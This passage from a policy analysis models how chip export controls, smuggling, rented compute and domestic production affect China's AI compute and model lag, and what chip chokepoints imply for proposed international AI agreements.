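Estimates of illegal diversion are poor, but the known amounts would speed up China's progress by weeks or months. Lind and Mastanduno cite a press estimate that $1 billion in NVIDIA chips was smuggled early in the second Trump administration. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 equals about 17,000 H100s a week. If each smuggled chip were worth one or two H100s, the total would equal two to four weeks of Huawei's output.

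Epoch AI's estimate of the HBM smuggled in 2026 equals about three weeks of Huawei's production. The true totals could be much higher, since journalists and analysts see only part of the trade. If ten times as many NVIDIA chips were smuggled, they would equal roughly five to nine months of Huawei's production.

Legal purchases have mattered more than smuggling. The high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 controls took effect softened the cutoff for about two years. A chokepoint holder can therefore probably preserve more leverage by closing the gap between announcing a rule and enforcing it than by stopping smuggling afterward. In a complete cutoff, stopping smuggling could matter more, because the target values the last few percent of supply most.

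### Whether controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency

ASML argues that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own chipmaking tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has a financial interest in the debate because it would lose sales under the MATCH Act. Lind and Mastanduno have no such interest, and they also think that controls may be accelerating Chinese innovation. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a competitive AI model with relatively few advanced chips. The rare-earth evidence also supports them, since scarcity after 2010 led to more patents for ways to do without the restricted elements.

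The next table divides China's policy at the Huawei cutoff of 2019 and the wider American controls of 2022.

| Period | Main state chip fund | Target or rule | Spending on chipmaking equipment in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 139 billion yuan, 2014 | 40% self-sufficiency in core components by 2020 and 70% by 2025 | About $13 billion in 2018 |
| 2019 to 2022 | 204 billion yuan, 2019 | Same targets | About $28 billion in 2022 |
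| After 2022 | 344 billion yuan, 2024 | At least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers | About $50 billion in 2024 |

The size of the state funds is weak evidence that controls backfired. China set its self-sufficiency targets years before the Huawei cutoff, and officials were already raising money for the second fund in 2018. That fund was 47% larger than the first. The third was only 15% larger than the roughly 300 billion yuan it would have reached at the same growth rate. Equipment spending is also hard to interpret, because much of it went to stockpiling foreign machines.

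The behavior of Chinese chipmakers is better evidence. China missed its 2020 target by a wide margin, largely because its fabs preferred foreign tools and its phone makers preferred foreign chips. After the controls took away that choice for some of these companies, Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment purchases more than tripled in three years. Lind and Mastanduno also report that the latest phase of state funding is aimed at lithography and chip-design software, where foreign suppliers are hardest to replace.

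China has progressed faster in etching and deposition than in DUV lithography, which was under looser controls. This fits the claim that controls backfire, though lithography is also harder. EUV is a counterexample, because the coalition has withheld it completely and China has progressed slowest there. Withholding an input creates demand for a replacement but doesn't make one easier to build.

*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) cites the political scientist David Baldwin's view that one should judge an economic measure against what would have happened without it. For chip controls, nobody can observe that alternative. China might have kept missing its targets while its companies bought the best foreign tools. Or it might have used those tools to train engineers and build larger chipmakers, then replaced its suppliers anyway, as it did in solar panels. In the first case, the controls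 greatly shortened the coalition's leverage, and in the second, they shortened it little or even extended it.

Controls can speed up self-sufficiency and still leave China with less computing power. Huawei used TSMC's most advanced processes until 2020 and could probably have continued without the controls. It would have had more and better AI processors, and it would have been a less important customer for SMIC. The benefits of controls also come before the drawbacks. If controls brought China's serious work on EUV forward by five years, the coalition might lose its EUV monopoly in the late 2030s instead of the early 2040s, but China has already gone without millions of processors in the 2020s.

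## How long a cutoff holds back AI development

A country cut off from new AI processors falls behind only gradually, because it can keep running the ones it already has, its installed compute, while other countries add more. The harm from the cutoff shrinks only when the country's own factories supply nearly as many processors as it would have bought.

Suppose that without a cutoff, a country's installed compute would double every year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8, which requires deliveries of 1, 2 and 4 units. The table compares a cutoff that permanently reduces deliveries to 30% of those amounts with one after which domestic factories raise them to 60% and then 90%.

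| Installed compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Deliveries stay at 30% | 1.3 (65%) | 1.9 (48%) | 3.1 (39%) |
| Deliveries are 30%, then 60%, then 90% | 1.3 (65%) | 2.5 (63%) | 6.1 (76%) |

Recovery is fast in the last row because, in a market that doubles every year, each year's deliveries equal everything installed before. If deliveries stay at a fraction d of normal, and compute would otherwise grow g-fold a year, then after t years the country has

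share of normal compute = d + (1 − d) / gᵗ

The share falls towards d but never below it. One can also express the harm as a delay, the time by which the country trails its own path without a cutoff:

delay in years = ln(1 / share) / ln(g)

If chip deliveries stay at 30%, the target country is about 16 months behind after three years and never falls more than 21 months behind. A partial cutoff therefore causes a limited delay, however long the cutoff lasts. If the country gets no chips, it falls another year behind every year.

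The example assumes that chips never wear out. Good public figures on how long chips last are hard to find, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts and keeps them for multiple years. If every chip lasted exactly four years and a country's stock had been doubling annually, the country would have 80% of its stock two years after its last delivery, 53% after three years, and none after four. In practice, it would repair old chips and run them longer.

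### What current figures imply for China

The world's installed compute has grown faster than in the example, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. New deliveries have grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The lower figure is the better guide to the next few years, because the installed total can't keep growing faster than deliveries.

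Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Most of it is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

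Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. At the top of the range, the total would be closer to 3 million.

Suppose the coalition stops all sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China at the start of 2027, and stops the smuggling too. China might have 4 million H100-equivalents by then. The next table assumes that its compute would grow 2.5-fold a year without the cutoff. In the slow case, Chinese factories add 1 million, 2 million and 4 million H100-equivalents over the three years. In the fast case, they add 1.5 million, 4 million and 10 million. Both cases are rough assumptions based on the earlier forecasts of Chinese memory production.

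| End of year | No cutoff | Cutoff, slow Chinese production | Cutoff, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 million | 5 million (50%) | 5.5 million (55%) |
| 2028 | 25 million | 7 million (28%) | 9.5 million (38%) |
| 2029 | 62.5 million | 11 million (18%) | 19.5 million (31%) |
| Delay by end of 2029 | – | 23 months | 15 months |

Even in the fast case, Chinese factories supply only about a quarter of the compute China would otherwise have added each year. That fraction hardly rises because the shortfall grows quickly along with Chinese output. The recovery in the first example therefore hasn't begun by 2029.

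The assumption that China's compute would grow 2.5-fold a year without a cutoff may be too high. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might not buy that many chips even if they were allowed to. If China's compute would only have doubled each year, the cutoff leaves it with 34% to 61% of the compute it would otherwise have had by the end of 2029, a delay of 9 to 18 months.

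Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, reaches broadly similar results with a different method. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, together with an end to licensed sales of NVIDIA's H200, raises the American lead in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold.

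| American lead in 2030, by Rhodium Group's estimates | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict controls | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Strict controls thus multiply the lead in 2030 by 3.4 or 1.7. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that equals about 16 or 7 months. Rhodium Group's strong-growth case is more favorable to China than the calculation above because it has the American lead shrinking after 2027. The difference depends mainly on how fast China can make chips, which nobody outside its industry can forecast well.

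Sales before a cutoff matter a great deal because the holder can't take them back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s sold in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so those sales would have more than doubled China's stock of computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* reports that the licensing rules cap sales to China at half of American sales. That allows large volumes in principle, but NVIDIA has shipped far less.

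### Getting by without new chips

Chinese companies can rent foreign chips instead of buying them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out this rented compute, which was generally legal until November 2026. That month the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed much of this loophole. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), data centres anywhere now need a licence for controlled chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

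Enforcement will be difficult because a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. But renting out compute gives the chokepoint holder an advantage over exporting chips, because a cloud company can end the service the same day. If China did most of its AI work on rented American chips, a cutoff would immediately reduce its usable compute instead of slowing the growth of that compute.

A target can also pool the chips it has. China launched a national network in 2022 to share computing power across the country, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Pooling helps with serving users, but training a large model works best on chips in one place with very fast connections between them, and China has few such places. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI data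 centres. They found that the site has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Chinese developers can train and run AI models on domestic chips, but at a higher cost. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, but concludes that developers can still train on them when they have to. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for NVIDIA's B300. At those prices, it finds that the Huawei chip offers only about 30% as much raw computing power per dollar, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often limits models when they generate answers. The extra cost may therefore be larger for training than for everyday use. A government could cover it if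 enough chips were available.

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold saving each year. In a more recent example from Stanford HAI, the American model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), thanks to more careful selection of training data.

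A target can get these savings from others, because researchers publish many of their methods, engineers change jobs, and developers can train a model on a better model's answers. Export controls on chips don't prevent any of this. But efficiency is only a partial substitute for chips, since the countries with more compute can use the same methods and test more ideas of their own.

### Why a large compute gap has produced a small model gap

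The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China but leads in AI models by only six to nine months, according to Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026). Other comparisons of public models give similar or smaller gaps. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed ones (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

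If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a sevenfold gap in compute equals about 25 months of growth. Chinese models are only three to nine months behind, so their developers are doing much better than you would expect from their share of the hardware.

One reason is that models are trained by individual companies, and many of America's chips serve customers or belong to firms that aren't building the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that a lot of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading labs. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes this central to its scenario, in which a fivefold American advantage gives a lead of only three to six months because China puts two-thirds of its compute into a single national project. If China did that today, the project would have about 7% of the world's AI compute, which is within the 5% to 10% that AI Futures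 Project gave for OpenAI when it wrote the scenario.

Copying explains another part of it, as does compute missing from official totals. Benchmarks also measure how well a model performs a task once, and are a poor guide to how many people can use it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that total compute would matter more for economic transformation. A country with few chips may have an excellent model and still be unable to run millions of copies of it. This limit matters more as companies use AI agents in large teams.

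If the current relation between China's compute lag and its model lag held during a cutoff, the 15 to 23 months of compute delay in the earlier table would add only about two to eight months to the model lag. That relation might not hold, because a complete cutoff would also remove the smuggled and rented chips that have helped keep the model lag small. Chinese companies would also have to divide a nearly fixed stock of chips between training new models and serving a growing number of users. The eventual delay in models is likely to fall between the two-to-eight-month estimate and the full compute delay.

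### Keeping a state behind and keeping it below a danger level

The value of such a delay depends on the aim of the cutoff. If the aim is to keep a state behind the holder, the cutoff can succeed even while that state keeps improving, as long as the holder improves faster. By this measure, the figures above favour the coalition, since the compute gap keeps widening for at least three years.

A few months of extra lead could matter a lot if AI begins to build its own successors without human help. Rhodium Group describes the significance of that step as the main disagreement in Washington. Anthropic and others argue that whoever leads at that point might gain a decisive advantage, while NVIDIA co-founder Jensen Huang treats it as another step in ordinary development. If Huang is right, a cutoff that extends the United States' lead by eight months gives it better products for those months,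 but not a decisive advantage.

An AI safety agreement aims instead to stop anyone from building a system above some fixed level of danger. A widening gap doesn't guarantee this, because a state can be far behind the leader and still reach that level. The relevant comparison is between the compute needed to build the dangerous system and the compute the state already has.

Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for that system to a third each year. With a complete cutoff and no domestic production, the state must rely on algorithms alone to close the gap. Without a cutoff, its compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, so the gap shrinks 7.5-fold a year.

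| Compute needed today, relative to what the state has | Time to reach it with a complete cutoff | Time without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same or less | None | None |
| 10 times as much | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 times as much | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |

In this calculation, a complete cutoff nearly doubles the waiting time but does not delay a state that already has enough chips. It works much better if it starts early, because by the time a dangerous system looks close, the target will probably need few or no new deliveries.

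The calculation may overstate how quickly an isolated state would reach that point. If an agreement stopped research everywhere else, the violator would have fewer new methods to copy, and its own experiments would use scarce chips. On the other hand, its factories would presumably produce some chips, and it could put nearly all of its compute into one project.

China already has enough chips for very large training runs. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a well-run training job might use 40%. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the stock China probably had at the end of 2025, could carry out 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about five months.

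### If both sides stop selling

China would probably respond to a cutoff of chips and tools by withholding its minerals. The two measures would hurt different people. The next table assumes that both begin at the start of 2027, that neither side gives way, and that Taiwan keeps supplying the coalition.

| Year | Who is hurt in China | Who is hurt in the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI companies lose most of their new chips but keep using the old ones | Carmakers and arms makers run short of magnets within weeks or months, and chip and tool companies lose Chinese sales |
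| 2028 | AI companies have about a third of the compute they expected, and chipmakers start to lack parts for imported machines | Firms without large stocks still ration magnets, while others redesign their products |
| 2029 | The compute gap is still widening, and more imported machines stand idle | Shortages ease for gallium and light rare earths if new plants open quickly |
| 2030–2032 | Domestic memory improves, but the best processors remain out of reach | Shortages end for magnets and then heavy rare earths in the fast case, and continue in the slow one |
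| After 2032 | Chipmakers rely more and more on Chinese machines, still without EUV | Mainly users of heavy rare earths, in the slow case |

A cutoff of Chinese minerals would do little harm to AI developers in the coalition, because their data centres need so few magnets. China can use its minerals to hurt the coalition's economy as a whole, but they are poorly suited to targeting its AI. War on the Rocks similarly calls China's chokepoint "inherently imprecise".

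The minerals still give leverage, because a government facing closed car factories may end a cutoff even if it is working as planned. Chip companies would also press it to do so. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that American firms could lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year if the United States alone stopped trading with China. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion, and Chinese firms only $9 billion. Long wants export controls kept to a minimum, but the estimate also shows why allies matter so much. In a joint cutoff, allied firms would have to turn down those extra sales and lose some of their existing ones.

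China would probably suffer more from a general break in the chip trade. Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But the Chinese government may be able to tolerate more economic damage than elected governments that depend on car workers' votes.

Whether the coalition or China recovers first depends on which assumptions are right. Here, the coalition counts as recovered when plants outside China meet half of the coalition's normal demand, and China counts as recovered when its factories make half of the compute it would otherwise have added each year. The dates for China are judgements based on the earlier forecasts for its memory and lithography.

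| | Coalition's minerals | China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Light rare earths in 2030, magnets in 2031, heavy rare earths in 2032 | First half of the 2030s |
| Slow | Light rare earths in 2034, magnets in 2037, heavy rare earths later still | Late 2030s or after |

If both sides are fast, the coalition probably recovers first, by a small margin. If the coalition is fast and China is slow, the coalition recovers at least five years before China. China recovers first only if it is fast and the coalition is slow, which could happen if allied governments refuse to pay for plants or if they build them separately. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States can match China's scale only as part of a coalition. If both sides are slow, the cutoff would last into the late 2030s, and it is hard to believe either side would hold out that long.

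An early settlement is more likely, as in 2025, when the two governments traded design software for mineral licences within months. It would also undo most of the effect on AI. Suppose the cutoff ends after one year and China then buys chips at the rate it would have reached without the cutoff. In the slow case, its installed compute falls to 50% of normal at the end of 2027 but returns to 80% a year later and 92% the year after that. By then China is about a month behind where it would otherwise have been.

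A blockade of Taiwan would change all of this, because the coalition would lose most of its own new chips. American plants could meet only a small part of the country's needs this decade. The United States would still keep its roughly sevenfold lead over China in installed compute for as long as neither side could add many chips.

### What proposals for AI agreements assume

Several proposals for international AI agreements rely on the concentration of chip supply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is a good thing to regulate because governments can detect it, measure it and deny it to others, and because so few companies make the hardware.

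*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies, much as aviation authorities judge whether another country supervises its airlines properly. Member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to those countries.

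The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. States would have to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and put them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make new AI chips.

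These proposals should work against most countries. A country without its own chip industry has no other supplier if the coalition and China both refuse to sell, and it would need well over a decade to build the whole supply chain itself. If China stays outside the agreement, it could supply such a country, but only by giving up processors that its own companies badly want.

China is a harder target. It would probably lose one to two years of compute progress in the first three years of a complete cutoff, and it can retaliate. The United States would be harder still. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle stop supplying it, but it has most of the world's installed compute, and their factories depend on American tools and software. Countries can't easily use a chokepoint to enforce an agreement against the leader of the coalition that controls it. MIRI's draft partly addresses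 this by making both China and the United States members from the start, but supply-chain leverage can't keep them in the agreement.

The chips that countries already own are the most serious difficulty. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. China had an estimated stock of around 2,000 times that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so withholding new chips would not keep it below MIRI's limit. Inspectors have to find and monitor the existing chips. If a government then expels the inspectors, it can start a forbidden training run the next day, and a cutoff can only limit how fast it adds chips.

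The concentration of chip production is more useful for counting chips than for withholding them. A few factories make nearly all new processors, so inspectors can record each one as it leaves the plant, and no government has to carry out a costly threat. Counting stops working once a state can run a secret fab. For leading-edge chips, that would probably take a state much longer than building an ordinary domestic industry, because a fab is large and uses as much electricity as a town, which makes it hard to hide.

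Chips sold before the agreement could still go uncounted. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so MIRI's threshold looks reasonably safe with today's methods. But if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a state could wait 18 months and then train an equally capable model on the same cluster in under a year. This is a good reason for the draft to ban some AI research as well as large training runs, but no supply-chain chokepoint can enforce the research ban.
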